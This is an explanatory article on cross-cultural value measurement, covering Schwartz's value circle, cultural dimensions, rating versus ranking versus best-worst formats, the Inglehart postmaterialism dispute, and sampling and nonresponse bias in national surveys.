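# Measuring value priorities across cultures and what stated rankings can show

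## What value priorities are and how Schwartz's theory arranges them

Psychologists and sociologists who study values across cultures ask people in many countries how much security, freedom, tradition, pleasure or the welfare of others matters to them, then compare the resulting rankings. Much of this work is based on a theory that Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, published in 1992. He listed ten values that he expects people in every society to recognise, and arranged them in a circle according to which are compatible and which conflict. Researchers have used the theory to study voting, religious observance and choice of occupation, and some now give the same questionnaires to AI systems.

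### Values, attitudes and norms

In this literature, a value is a desirable goal that applies across situations and serves as a guiding principle in a person's life. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, a chapter written for the European Social Survey (a large survey run across Europe every two years), Schwartz lists six features of values that he takes from earlier writers. Values are beliefs tied to feeling, so people who prize independence get worked up when someone threatens it. They refer to desirable goals. They carry over from one setting to another, as honesty does from work to sport. People use them as standards for judging actions, policies and each other. People also rank some values above others, and the relative importance of their values guides what they do. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* (Sheppard, Bizumic and colleagues,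 2026) still describes personal values as broad, mostly stable life goals that hold across situations and vary in importance from person to person.

A value priority is the importance of one value relative to the other values of the same person or group. Someone who calls security and every other value very important has therefore not given security priority. A stated ranking is an order of values that researchers derive from what people say. Respondents may order the values themselves, or they may rate each one separately and leave the researcher to work out the order.

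Attitudes are narrower than values. Hanel, Foad and Maio (2021), in *Attitudes and Values*, describe them as likes and dislikes towards anything a person can evaluate, from a mosquito in the bedroom to capitalism. Attitudes can be negative, whereas values are mostly positive. Norms are narrower than values because they are expectations about how people should behave in a certain kind of situation. A woman may value tradition (a value), be fond of the old church in her village (an attitude), and cover her head when she goes in because people there expect it (a norm). The line between values and norms is less sharp for groups. As Oyserman (2015) points out in *Values*, societies have their own priorities, which take the form of guidelines about what people ought to do.

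Survey researchers often ask for opinions and infer values from them. Schwartz thinks this is risky because different values can lead to the same opinion. A person who picks freedom of speech as the most important goal for the country may be tolerant and intellectually open, or may belong to an intolerant fringe group that fears the government.

Asking about values directly avoids that problem, but the answers are vaguer. Hanel and colleagues report a study in which people in Brazil, India and the UK described situations where a given value was relevant. For equality, some thought of treating all children the same, others of equal pay for women and men, and others of abolishing racism. Only Indians mentioned caste. Within each country, it was rare for more than half the participants to mention the same example. A high rating for equality therefore shows that someone prioritizes it, but rather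 little about what they would count as equal treatment.

### From Rokeach's lists to ten values

The American psychologist Milton Rokeach gave respondents two lists of 18 values and had them rank each list from most to least important. Each value had a short gloss, such as "Obedient (dutiful, respectful)". *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* (Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio, 2018) reports that Rokeach found many links between these rankings and people's attitudes and behaviour, but had no method for predicting how different values would relate to each other or to anything else. Schwartz objects that no theory guided the choice of values and that the lists left out important content, such as tradition and power.

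Schwartz starts from what values are for. He argues that people everywhere face three requirements: they have biological needs, they must coordinate with others, and their groups must survive and do tolerably well. In his account, values are the words people need for their goals in order to pursue them together. Conformity, for example, comes from the need to restrain impulses that would hurt others, since conversations and groups soon break down without that restraint. Self-direction comes from the individual's need for mastery and the demands of autonomy in dealing with other people.

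The table lists the ten values in their order around the circle. The examples come from the 56 or 57 items that people rate in the Schwartz Value Survey, his oldest questionnaire.

| Value | Goal | Examples | Wider group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | creativity, choosing own goals | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | a varied life, daring | Openness to change |
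| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | enjoying life | Shared between openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society | ambition, being capable | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | wealth, authority | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability for oneself, one's relationships and society | social order, family security | Conservation |
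| Conformity | Restraint of whatever would upset others or breach expectations | politeness, obedience | Conservation |
| Tradition | Commitment to the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion | devoutness, humility | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is often in contact with | helpfulness, loyalty | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Understanding and protection for all people and for nature | equality, protecting the environment | Self-transcendence |

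Some of these values are very similar. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz explains that achievement and power both concern social esteem, but achievement seeks it through performing well in concrete situations and power through a dominant position in the social system. Conformity means deferring to people one deals with regularly, such as parents, teachers or bosses, whose expectations may change, while tradition means deferring to customs and ideas from the past. People may cooperate out of either benevolence or conformity, but those motivated by conformity do so to avoid trouble.

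Schwartz admits that no test could settle whether his list of ten values is complete, but he reports a check in 18 countries. Local researchers added items that they thought his questionnaire had missed. These items correlated as expected with the values to which he had assigned them in advance, and no eleventh value emerged.

### The circle

Schwartz's theory arranges values in a circle because acting on one value has consequences for others. Working for personal success tends to strengthen one's social position, so achievement and power are compatible. It also tends to get in the way of helping people, so achievement and benevolence conflict. Neighbouring values on the circle share a motive, and the further apart two values are, the more their motives conflict.

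Two oppositions summarise Schwartz's arrangement of values. Self-transcendence values (universalism and benevolence), which concern the interests of others, oppose self-enhancement values (power and achievement), which concern the pursuit of one's own interests. Openness to change values (self-direction and stimulation), which emphasise independence and new experience, oppose conservation values (security, conformity and tradition), which emphasise order and self-restriction.

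Schwartz's example of an everyday choice is whether to go to church. Going may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence, but it takes up a morning that could have gone to pleasure, novelty or doing as one likes. Schwartz (2022) notes that people do pursue competing values, but through different acts, at different times and in different settings. Someone who cares about both sets of values might attend the service one Sunday and climb a mountain the next. On any one Sunday, though, that person has to give something up, and Schwartz expects the relative importance of the values at stake to guide the choice.

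The idea has a mathematical form. Call the angle between two values on the circle θ. In the simplest version, the correlation between people's scores on those two values is

r(θ) = a + b cos θ, with b greater than zero.

The correlation is highest for close neighbours, falls as the angle grows, and reaches its minimum, a − b, at 180 degrees. The constant a reflects anything that raises all the correlations together, such as a habit of giving high ratings to everything, so opposed values need not correlate negatively in raw data even if the theory is right. Schwartz does not require the ten values to be evenly spaced.

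The same logic applies to anything else that values might predict. If an attitude correlates most strongly with one value, its correlations with the others should decrease in both directions around the circle and be lowest near the opposite point. In the European Social Survey of 2002–3, more than 35,000 respondents said how far they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. As Schwartz had expected, agreement correlated positively with universalism and hedonism and negatively with conformity and tradition. Hanel and colleagues also cite experiments in which Maio, Pakizeh and others got people to change the importance they gave to one kind of value. Adjacent values moved in the same direction, opposing values moved in the other, and values at right angles did not change. These experiments are better evidence of a real conflict between values than any correlation,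 but they concern changes within individuals and don't show how widely the pattern holds.

Schwartz later divided the circle in two more ways. One division separates values with a personal focus (openness to change and self-enhancement) from values with a social focus (conservation and self-transcendence). The other separates growth values (openness to change and self-transcendence) from self-protection values (self-enhancement and conservation), on the idea that people pursue power, security or conformity partly to cope with anxiety.

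### Nineteen values on the same circle

If motives blend into one another around a circle, like colours, the borders between the ten values are drawn for convenience. Schwartz wrote in 1992 that his partition was arbitrary and that a better one might replace it. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) proposed a finer division.

They took each of the ten definitions and asked whether it contained separable parts. Then they looked for those parts in data they already had: maps of the associations between items in 344 samples from 83 countries, and four earlier statistical studies. Stimulation might have split into excitement, novelty and challenge, but the items stayed together, so it remained one value. Hedonism and achievement also stayed whole. The rest divided as follows:

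- Self-direction became freedom of thought and freedom of action.
- Power became dominance over people and control of resources. Face, meaning the protection of one's public image, became a value of its own on the border with security.
- Security became personal and societal.
- Conformity became compliance with rules and the avoidance of upsetting other people.
- Tradition kept its customs and lost humility, which now stands alone between conservation and self-transcendence.
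- Benevolence became caring for one's own group and being dependable within it.
- Universalism became concern for all people, protection of nature, and tolerance.

Narrower values allow more precise findings. In a study of Italy, Spain and Germany, people who stressed societal security tended to see immigration as harmful, but personal security did not predict that view. A single security score would have hidden this difference. Researchers who do not need the detail can combine neighbouring values to recover the original ten, or the four wider groups.

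Schwartz and colleagues tested the scheme with a new questionnaire of 57 items, three for each value, on 6,059 people in ten countries. The analyses supported 19 distinct values and largely supported the predicted order, but some placements remain doubtful. In more than half of the earlier samples that had used one of Schwartz's questionnaires, protection of nature appeared next to humility instead of next to the other two universalism values. Health has no reliable place in the order, and Schwartz and colleagues suspect that its meaning varies a good deal between cultures. The sample was also narrow for a theory meant to apply to everyone. Six of the countries were European, the other four were Israel, Turkey, New Zealand and the United States, and nearly two thirds of the participants were students.

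### Same structure, same order: two different claims

Writers on universal values often confuse two claims. The first, about structure, is that in every country people who prize stimulation tend to care less about tradition. The second, about order, is that in every country people on average put benevolence above power. Structure concerns how ratings correlate across people within a country, and order concerns average ratings. If every Norwegian rated security one point higher, security would move up the Norwegian order, but the correlations would not change. Two countries could also have the same averages but quite different correlations. Schwartz's circle is a claim about structure only. The average order is fairly similar across countries, but showing this requires separate evidence.

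The early evidence for this structure came from multidimensional scaling, which Bilsky and Janik, in *The structural organization of human values*, call a central approach in this research. The method turns correlations into a map on which items that people rate alike appear close together. The researcher then checks whether the map divides into ten regions in the predicted order. Schwartz reports that it did, with some exceptions, in 210 samples from 67 countries, most of them samples of schoolteachers or students. With a simpler questionnaire, in which people say how similar they are to a described person, the circle appeared in almost all of 31 samples. A few values overlapped among Black South Africans and among 12-year-old Ugandan girls, though less than with the older survey.

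Reading a map by eye leaves room for judgement. Schwartz and Boehnke published the first formal statistical test in 2004, in *Evaluating the structure of human values with confirmatory factor analysis*, but they pooled their samples, so the test could not show differences between countries. Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012) raise both objections in *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*, and add that multidimensional scaling is biased towards producing circles.

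Their own test used 318 tables of correlations among the ten values, from 65 countries and about 250,000 people. They sorted the tables into eight clusters with similar patterns and fitted a circular model to each. Three clusters, with 151 of the tables, matched the theory well both statistically and in the order of the values. German-speaking and Latin European countries were prominent in these clusters. Two clusters, with 79 tables, clearly did not fit the theory. One consisted almost entirely of European Social Survey data, mostly from Eastern Europe. The other was culturally mixed and included seven of the eight tables from sub-Saharan Africa. In both, the values formed two groups instead of a circle, with openness and self-enhancement in one and conservation and self-transcendence in the other.

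Region alone does not explain the failures, since other Eastern European samples fell into a better-fitting cluster. Response habits also matter. In another cluster, made up largely of Anglo and Latin American samples, even the most opposed values correlated at .62, which suggests that some people rated all the values highly.

When the diagonal between growth and self-protection disappears, the circle is reduced to the two clumps. In *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries*, Strack and Dobewall (2012) measured that diagonal directly in 33 countries of the European Social Survey. It accounted for 22% of the variance in answers in Austria in 2002 but 2% in Turkey in 2008, and for less than 5% in some or all rounds in Hungary, Romania, Slovakia and Ukraine. Across countries, its strength correlated at .76 with socioeconomic development. It was also weakest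 where people tended most to agree with every item, so the way people answer questionnaires may explain some of its weakness.

Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz (2018), in *Relations Among Higher Order Values Around the World*, reached much the same result with ten surveys and 104 countries. Both of the main oppositions appeared as expected. But in most countries values divided mainly by whether their focus was personal or social, and the contrast between growth and self-protection was pronounced only in richer ones. The two oppositions are therefore not independent of each other everywhere. Where they nearly merge, the circle flattens, and someone who prizes tradition is also likely to prize universalism.

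### Why whole cultures need other dimensions

Schwartz built a separate theory for comparing countries, rather than averaging people's scores on the circle's two oppositions, because a pattern among individuals need not reappear among countries. For example, three people in one country might rate authority and humility at 5 and 3, 4 and 4, and 3 and 5, while three people in another give 3 and 1, 2 and 2, and 1 and 3. Within each country, people who value authority more value humility less. But the country averages are 4 and 4 against 2 and 2, so the country that values authority more also values humility more. A society organised by rank might well rate both values highly, because it teaches its members both to respect authority and to accept their rank.

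Schwartz, in his chapter *Values: Cultural and Individual*, interprets the structure of values among individuals as an expression of personality and the structure among societies as an expression of culture. His culture-level theory, which he set out most fully in *A theory of cultural value orientations* (2006), has seven orientations on three dimensions. Embeddedness, in which people find meaning as part of a collective, opposes intellectual and affective autonomy. Hierarchy opposes egalitarianism. Mastery, or self-assertion, opposes harmony, or fitting into the world as it is. These dimensions form a circle of their own. Ralston, Egri and colleagues (2011) therefore reported the individual-level and societal-level dimensions separately when they published scores for managers and professionals in 50 societies.

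Geert Hofstede had earlier compared cultures using data from IBM employees. He began with four dimensions, including power distance and individualism versus collectivism, and later extended them to six. He held that these dimensions describe only differences between countries, so a country's score can't be applied to any particular citizen. Most of his questions concern work.

Ronald Inglehart's approach is simpler still. His respondents choose among goals for their country, such as fighting rising prices or protecting freedom of speech, and he places them on a single scale from materialism (physical and economic security) to postmaterialism (freedom and self-expression). Schwartz, who was proposing a rival measure, objects that the answers change with current events. He cites Clarke and colleagues, who replaced "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" and counted a substantially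 different number of materialists. However, Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio describe a direct comparison in which Inglehart's items were less closely related to one another than Schwartz's, but predicted outcomes such as openness to immigration, church attendance and life satisfaction more consistently.

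## Choosing between ratings, rankings and best-worst choices

A researcher who wants to know whether Norwegians put security above freedom can ask them to rank a list of values, rate each value separately, or pick the most and least important from a few values at a time. The three methods usually produce much the same average order, but they can lead to quite different conclusions about individuals and about which values conflict.

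### The main formats

Rokeach asked respondents to rank all 18 values on each list from 1 (most important) to 18. If a respondent ranks "Obedient" fourth, no other value on that list can be fourth. A full ranking therefore shows which value the respondent put higher in each of the 153 possible pairs.

The Schwartz Value Survey (SVS) asks people to rate how important each value is as a guiding principle in their lives. One item, for example, is creativity, glossed as "uniqueness, imagination". The scale runs from −1 (opposed to my principles) through 0 (not important), 3 (important) and 6 (very important) to 7 (of supreme importance). According to Lee, Soutar and Louviere's *An Alternative Approach to Measuring Schwartz's Values*, respondents first find the value that matters most to them and rate it. Next they find a value they oppose and rate it −1. If they oppose none, they rate their least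 important value 0 or 1. They then rate the rest, having already used both ends of the scale.

The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) uses short descriptions of people instead of abstract terms. One item, for example, describes a man who thinks it is important to be rich and wants a lot of money and expensive things. Respondents say how much the person is like them, from "very much like me" to "not like me at all", and the researcher infers their values from their answers. This is still a rating format, because respondents judge each portrait separately and can give two portraits the same answer. The European Social Survey's Human Values Scale works the same way.

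Inglehart's standard question offers four goals for the country over the next ten or fifteen years: maintaining order, giving people more say in government decisions, fighting rising prices, and protecting freedom of speech. Respondents choose the most important and the second most important. Those who choose order and prices count as materialists, those who choose more say and free speech as postmaterialists, and everyone else as mixed. Four of the six possible pairs are mixed, so someone choosing at random would count as mixed two times out of three. The World Values Survey also has a longer version, which *Postmaterialism in world societies* (1999) describes as three sets of four goals.

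In best-worst scaling, respondents see a short list of items, choose the most and least important, and then do the same with a different combination. A screen in Lee and colleagues' survey might include "Helpful, honest, forgiving" for benevolence and "Devout, accepting portion in life, humble" for tradition.

### What rankings and ratings cost

Moors, Vriens and colleagues (2016), in *Two of a kind*, trace the choice of format to an old disagreement about what values are. The anthropologist Kluckhohn called values conceptions of the desirable, which suggests that a person can hold each one to any degree. Rokeach defined a value as a preference for one way of living over its opposite, which suggests asking people to choose. A value priority is relative by definition, so rankings seem the natural way to measure it. Jacoby (2011), in *Measuring Value Choices*, thinks most researchers would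 agree if rankings were as easy to collect as ratings.

*The Measurement of Values for Children*, an early comparison of rating and ranking, cites an estimate that ranking takes three times as long. Ranking also demands concentration, and a long list is hard to rank over the telephone. Respondents who care equally about honesty and loyalty must still put one first, so their ranking looks the same as that of someone with a firm preference. Rankings are also ipsative, meaning that each respondent's scores add up to the same total. One value can therefore rise only if another falls, and ordinary statistical methods can give misleading results.

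Ratings are quick, allow ties and let people record outright opposition to a value. But hardly anyone thinks honesty or family security unimportant, so the answers bunch at the top of the scale. This is a problem mainly because some people rate nearly everything highly while others are more sparing, which pushes up all the correlations between ratings. If the habit is more common in one country than another, it can also distort comparisons between them.

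Moors and colleagues warn against treating all uniformly high ratings as error. A person whose job is central to their life may sincerely think that pay, colleagues and interesting tasks all matter a great deal. Their high ratings then contain real information that a ranking would lose, although they look the same as a careless respondent's.

### The same qualities, ranked and rated

The best-known comparison of ratings and rankings comes from the 1980 General Social Survey, a survey of American adults. Alwin and Krosnick (1985), in *The measurement of values in surveys*, compared answers about 13 qualities that people might want in a child, including honesty, good manners, obedience and curiosity. The survey randomly assigned respondents to one of two formats. Some chose the three most desirable qualities and the most desirable of those, then the three least important and the least important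 of those. Others rated every quality on a five-point scale.

Alwin and Krosnick found that the two formats produced similar average orders but different underlying structures. *The Measurement of Values for Children*, which analyses the parents in the same experiment, reports a correlation of .966 between the average orders of the 655 parents who ranked and the 318 who rated. In both orders, honesty came first and the last value was acting as a boy or girl should.

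The rankings produced a single dimension, with qualities of self-direction, such as good judgement and curiosity, at one end and qualities of conformity, such as obedience and cleanliness, at the other. In the ratings, self-direction and conformity formed two separate factors, meaning underlying tendencies inferred from answers that go together. These correlated at .678, so parents who rated obedience highly also tended to rate curiosity highly. One would conclude from the rankings that American parents were divided between two ideas of upbringing, but one might conclude from the ratings that some parents wanted more of every quality.

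Ranking makes qualities compete, so some will appear opposed, while in ratings, differences in how generously people rate raise the correlations between qualities. *The Measurement of Values for Children* therefore also reports how well parents' education, occupation, income, race and religion predicted their position between self-direction and conformity. These accounted for 44% of the variation in the rankings and 27% in the ratings, even after an adjustment for how generously each parent rated overall. That favours rankings, at least for this contrast. But the one-dimensional model did not fit the ranking data well, so dividing parents into those who value self-direction and those who value conformity leaves out a good deal about their values.

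Krosnick and Alwin (1988) suspected that the difference came from people who avoid hard choices by giving every quality the same high rating. In *A Test of the Form-Resistant Correlation Hypothesis*, they took 466 adults from the same survey and excluded those who had not differentiated between the qualities. The remaining ratings gave results much closer to the rankings. *Ranking vs. Rating* (Hino and Imai, 2008) reports that about 10% had given all 13 qualities the same rating. Hino and Imai also point out that excluding these people removes anyone who thought carefully and really did value the qualities equally.

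The 1980 experiment cannot show how the same person would answer in both formats, because each respondent saw only one. Moors and colleagues therefore asked people about their work values twice, two months apart. Some ranked both times, some rated both times, and some switched in one direction or the other. The researchers analysed the ratings for relative preferences, as one would a ranking, rather than for factors. A large share of respondents showed the same broad preference in both formats, such as preferring interesting work to good pay. If that holds for other values, some of the earlier disagreement came from how researchers analysed ratings rather than from how people answered.

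Rankings have not outperformed ratings in every comparison. In *Rankings, ratings, and the measurement of values*, Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996) had the same participants rank and rate 42 values and concluded that the ratings had better predictive validity, meaning that they better predicted other things that values should predict. However, 42 values is a very long list to rank. Moors and colleagues cite other studies in which the two formats agreed about the most and least important items but not about those in the middle, where many choices in a long ranking may be arbitrary.

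Jacoby tested whether people have an order of values to report. In a 2006 internet survey, he showed American adults every possible set of three from five political values (freedom, equality, economic security, morality and social order) and asked which value in each set was most important and which was least. Every pair of values came up three times, so he could check whether people chose consistently. He could also check whether their choices were transitive, meaning that someone who prefers freedom to equality and equality to morality also prefers freedom to morality. Of the 812 people who completed the task, nobody chose consistently on all ten pairs, but more than 80% did on at least half of them. About 70% made choices that formed a full order.

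After the November election, 652 of the respondents ranked the same five values directly. The correlation between this ranking and the order implied by their earlier choices was .70 for the typical person and negative for about 12%. Jacoby considers whether people really changed their minds but thinks measurement error is more likely. I put more weight on the 30% whose choices formed no order. A ranking question would have produced a complete ranking for each of them, and nobody reading the data could have told these rankings from the others.

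McCarty and Shrum tested a compromise between rating and choosing, the least-most procedure, in which respondents pick the most and least important values on a list and then rate all of them. In two experiments, this spread the ratings out more than rating alone did and made the underlying structure clearer. The procedure worked with Rokeach's values and with a shorter list of nine, and on both ten-point and hundred-point scales. The SVS opens with similar steps, but they do not prevent ratings from bunching together.

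### Best-worst scaling

Soutar (2021) credits best-worst scaling to Jordan Louviere, who came up with it at the University of Alberta in 1988. The method breaks a ranking into small choices. The example below arranges seven values in seven sets of three so that each value appears three times and each pair appears together exactly once.

| Set shown | Most important | Least important |
|---|---|---|
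| Benevolence, security, self-direction | Benevolence | Self-direction |
| Benevolence, universalism, achievement | Benevolence | Achievement |
| Benevolence, tradition, power | Benevolence | Power |
| Security, universalism, tradition | Security | Tradition |
| Security, achievement, power | Security | Power |
| Self-direction, universalism, power | Self-direction | Power |
| Self-direction, achievement, tradition | Self-direction | Tradition |

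A value's score is the number of times the respondent chose it as most important minus the number of times they chose it as least important. The respondent chose benevolence as most important three times, so it scores +3. Security scores +2. Self-direction was chosen as most important twice and least important once, so it scores +1. Universalism was in the middle every time and scores 0, followed by achievement at −1, tradition at −2 and power at −3.

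The even spacing is no accident. Two choices from a set of three settle all three of its pairs, because the value left over must lie between the other two. Seven sets therefore cover all 21 pairs. A value's score is half the difference between the number of values it beats and the number that beat it. If someone has a consistent order, the value in position r beats 7 − r others and loses to r − 1, so its score is

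[(7 − r) − (r − 1)] / 2 = 4 − r.

Now suppose that in the last set the respondent picks tradition as most important and self-direction as least. They have now put self-direction above universalism, universalism above tradition, and tradition above self-direction. Universalism and tradition both score 0, and self-direction and achievement both score −1. In this design, a tie always means that some of the choices form a cycle. The respondent may have been careless, or the values may be about equally important to them, and the scores cannot show which.

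A person's best-worst scores always add up to zero, because every choice of a most important value comes with a choice of a least important one. Like rankings, they are therefore ipsative. Someone who cares deeply about all seven values could get the same scores as someone who barely cares about any of them.

Lee, Soutar and Louviere applied the method to Schwartz's ten values. They assigned 202 members of an online panel in Western Australia to the SVS and 404 to a best-worst version. The best-worst group saw 11 screens and chose the most and least important value on each. Each value's score was its most-important choices minus its least-important choices, divided by the number of times it appeared, so scores ran from −1 to +1.

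Benevolence came first and power last in both groups, with tradition and stimulation just above power. The SVS hardly separated the values in the middle of the order. Universalism, security, self-direction and conformity all averaged 4.36, while on the best-worst scale they ranged from .18 for self-direction to .06 for security. The best-worst scores also reproduced Schwartz's circle more closely, with a correlation of .99 between the expected and observed order of the values, against .73 for the SVS. The questionnaire with the SVS took 12 minutes longer on average.

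The advantage of best-worst scaling is smaller than it looks, however. Lee and colleagues also asked how often people did things that should express particular values, and counted the significant correlations that the theory did not predict. Raw SVS ratings produced 86 and best-worst scores produced 28, but the ratings produced only 20 once they adjusted for each person's average SVS rating. So most of the problem with ratings was that some people rated everything higher than others did, which a simple adjustment corrected. Best-worst scaling makes the adjustment unnecessary and saves time, though one of the researchers testing the method was its inventor.

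*The best-worst scaling approach* (2008) reports that a later best-worst survey again reproduced Schwartz's structure, in a series of samples, and again took less time than the SVS. In *An Examination of the Relationship between Values and Holiday Benefits across Cultures*, Lee, Soutar and colleagues compared the method with rating scales in four countries and found that it produced more significant correlations between people's values and what they wanted from a holiday. The evidence for Schwartz's 19 narrower values depended on one portrait questionnaire until Lee, Sneddon and colleagues, including Schwartz, built a best-worst survey to measure them. *Testing and Extending Schwartz Refined Value Theory Using a Best–Worst Scaling Approach* reports three studies, with 784, 439 and 383 participants, that supported the refined theory and also a new value, animal welfare.

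The response options in a best-worst survey are also easier to translate than the SVS rating scale. Translators only need words for "most" and "least", rather than equivalents for "very important" and "of supreme importance" that are equally far apart in every language.

### Inglehart's index and the missing option

All the formats so far depend on the list containing what matters to people. The dispute over Inglehart's four goals shows what can happen when it doesn't. His theory is that people value whatever is scarce, and that conditions in youth have a lasting effect on their priorities. Europeans who grew up with war and depression should therefore keep caring about order and prices, and the share of postmaterialists should grow as younger, more secure generations replace them. The Euro-Barometer, a survey run twice a year in Western Europe, appeared to show this growth.

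His critics noticed that nobody could count as a materialist without choosing the fight against rising prices as a goal. This did little harm in the 1970s, when inflation was high. In the early 1980s inflation fell and unemployment rose, but the list had no goal about jobs. People who feared for their jobs had to choose other goals, and were classed as mixed or postmaterialist. Clarke and Dutt (1991), in *Measuring Value Change in Western Industrialized Societies*, reported that the index was very sensitive to short-term economic changes between 1976 and 1986, and traced part of the problem to the lack of an option about unemployment.

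Clarke, Kornberg and colleagues tested this in *The Effect of Economic Priorities on the Measurement of Value Change* (1999), with the experiments that Schwartz cites against Inglehart. Half the respondents got the standard question, and the other half got a version that replaced the goal about prices with one about jobs or unemployment. The German figures come from the first of the two times respondents answered.

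| Sample | Economic goal offered | Chose it first | Materialist | Postmaterialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 1996 | Prices | 15% | 25% | 17% |
| Canada, 1996 | Jobs | 52% | 38% | 11% |
| Western Germany, 1997 | Prices | 18% | 26% | 17% |
| Western Germany, 1997 | Unemployment | 53% | 43% | 6% |
| Eastern Germany, 1997 | Prices | 18% | 31% | 9% |
| Eastern Germany, 1997 | Unemployment | 64% | 52% | 2% |

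In 1997 the Germans also answered the other version about 15 minutes later, and on average about a third of them changed category. Among western Germans who had the standard question first, 69% of those classed as postmaterialists left that category once they could choose unemployment. Choices of the other goals changed too. Among those who had the unemployment version first, the share choosing maintaining order rose from 28% to 44% when prices replaced unemployment. This was presumably because order had lost its strongest competitor, not because people had come to care more about it in 15 minutes.

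*Measuring postmaterialism*, a reply in the same issue of the journal, concedes that inflation affects the answers but maintains that a substantial shift towards postmaterialism remains after controlling for it. *A Refined Inglehart Index of Materialism and Postmaterialism* also found a trend towards postmaterialism in selected European, Asian and South American countries after correcting for inflation and violent crime. The two sides also disagree about unemployment. The critics associated higher unemployment with more postmaterialists, while the reply holds that unemployment partly offset the effect of falling inflation. Clarke and colleagues object that the steady time trend in their opponents' models may reflect the economic changes of the early 1980s, and they doubt that more analysis of national averages can settle the dispute.

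The experiments show that the share of postmaterialists depends on which economic goal is on the list. A figure of 17% postmaterialists in Canada can therefore be interpreted only together with the question that produced it. In Clarke and colleagues' German analysis, which controlled for education, income, economic worries and question version, the odds of being postmaterialist instead of materialist were about 15 times as high among 18- to 25-year-olds as among the oldest group. The missing option does not explain this gap, but a single survey cannot show whether the young Germans will keep these priorities. In Canada there was no clear age pattern.

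The cause of such gaps is also in doubt. Duch and Taylor (1993), in *Postmaterialism and the Economic Condition*, found that the economy at the time of the interview affected people's answers but the economy of their youth did not, and that education explained why younger people scored higher. Inglehart, in *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006*, argued that 35 years of evidence had confirmed his prediction of change between generations. In *After Postmaterialism* (2016), he denied that he had ever predicted a steady rise regardless of economic conditions.

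Hino and Imai raise a different objection, which concerns the ranking format itself. Inglehart treats materialism and postmaterialism as opposite ends of one scale, but his format makes people rank the goals against each other, so some opposition will appear whatever they think. In a Japanese survey in 2007, Hino and Imai randomly assigned people to rank or rate his 12 goals, then corrected for the bias that each format introduces. In both groups, people who cared more about materialist goals also tended to care more about postmaterialist ones. Inglehart answered earlier critics of this kind by arguing that values are about priorities, so people should have to choose. That is a fair reason to use rankings, but it does not show that the two sets of goals are opposites.

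### Matching the format to the purpose

Ratings are usually good enough for finding the average order of values in a large population, and they are by far the cheapest method. They suit telephone surveys and long questionnaires, and the 1980 experiment suggests that the order will hardly change. Researchers should be wary of reading much into small gaps, though, and ratings can produce ties, as with the four Australian values at 4.36. Portraits are a better choice than abstract terms for respondents who are young or have little schooling.

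Studies of how individuals trade one value off against another need a format that makes them choose. A plain ranking is enough for five or six values. With ten or more, best-worst scaling is easier for respondents and less likely to produce an arbitrary order in the middle of the list. Finding out whether people have a settled order at all requires something like Jacoby's repeated choices rather than a single ranking.

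Only ratings can show that one group cares more than another about values in general, or that someone rejects a value outright. Where time allows, it makes sense to collect both ratings and choices, with the choices first, as in the least-most procedure. Inglehart's question takes a minute and is a reasonable way to track what people want from their government, provided the listed goals include the main economic concern at the time. But updating the list makes the results no longer comparable with earlier years, and if the list stays the same, the meaning of the answers can change over time.

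## Sampling, translating and fielding the survey

After choosing a question format, researchers have to decide who will answer, in which language, and whether an interviewer will be present. These decisions all affect a country's score, so two surveys can score the same country differently even if nobody's values have changed.

### Whose values a national score describes

Much of the early evidence on Schwartz's values came from schoolteachers and students. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared teachers from 56 countries and college students from 54 with 13 samples that they call representative or near representative. Everyone completed the SVS. The broad order of values was similar in all three sets, but the average scores for some values differed. The scores below are on the SVS scale from −1 to 7, adjusted for how highly each sample rated values overall.

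| Value | Teachers | Students | Representative or near representative samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | 2.92 | 3.43 | 3.08 |
| Hedonism | 3.41 | 3.82 | 3.73 |
| Tradition | 3.02 | 2.73 | 2.85 |

On average, students put stimulation well above tradition, and teachers put it slightly below. Schwartz and Bardi attribute such differences to the teachers' greater age, their place in established institutions and their obligations to other people. Part of the gap may come from the countries, since the two sets overlap only partly. Still, the two groups' stimulation scores differed by .51, more than the standard deviation across countries among either teachers (.41) or students (.34). Peru supplied only students and Ireland only teachers, so comparing their scores cannot separate a national difference from an occupational one.

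Comparing teachers in one country with teachers in another avoids this problem. Teachers are also the largest occupational group in most societies, and presumably pass values on to children. The comparison is fair as long as teachers differ from their compatriots in much the same way everywhere. Students are a riskier choice because they may be a small elite in one country and half a generation in another.

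A sample described as "representative" may not cover a whole country. Of the 13 samples, only those from Chile, Finland, France and Italy covered a whole national population, and Schwartz and Bardi say that the Italian one was not rigorously sampled. The Chinese score came from 208 factory workers in Shanghai, the Dutch one from employed men, and the South African one from 249 employed white people in Midrand.

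In a probability sample, everyone in the population has a known chance of selection, so researchers can calculate how far chance alone is likely to have moved the score. They cannot make people answer, though. In the UK part of the current European Social Survey (ESS), response rates at the end of January 2026 were 28% for interviews and 39% for questionnaires that people filled in themselves, according to UKRI's *European Social Survey Round 12 Data collection update January 2026* (2026). Fieldwork was still under way at the time. If R is the response rate, the average among people who answered differs from the average for everyone selected by

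(1 − R) × (average of respondents − average of nonrespondents).

Suppose nonrespondents would rate tradition .3 higher than respondents do, which is about the gap between teachers and students. The survey's tradition score would then be about .22 too low with a response rate of 28%, and about .18 too low with 39%. Researchers can weight the answers so that the sample matches the population in age and education. Weighting helps only as far as age and education account for the difference, so some bias would remain if conformists were more willing to answer surveys than other people of the same age and schooling.

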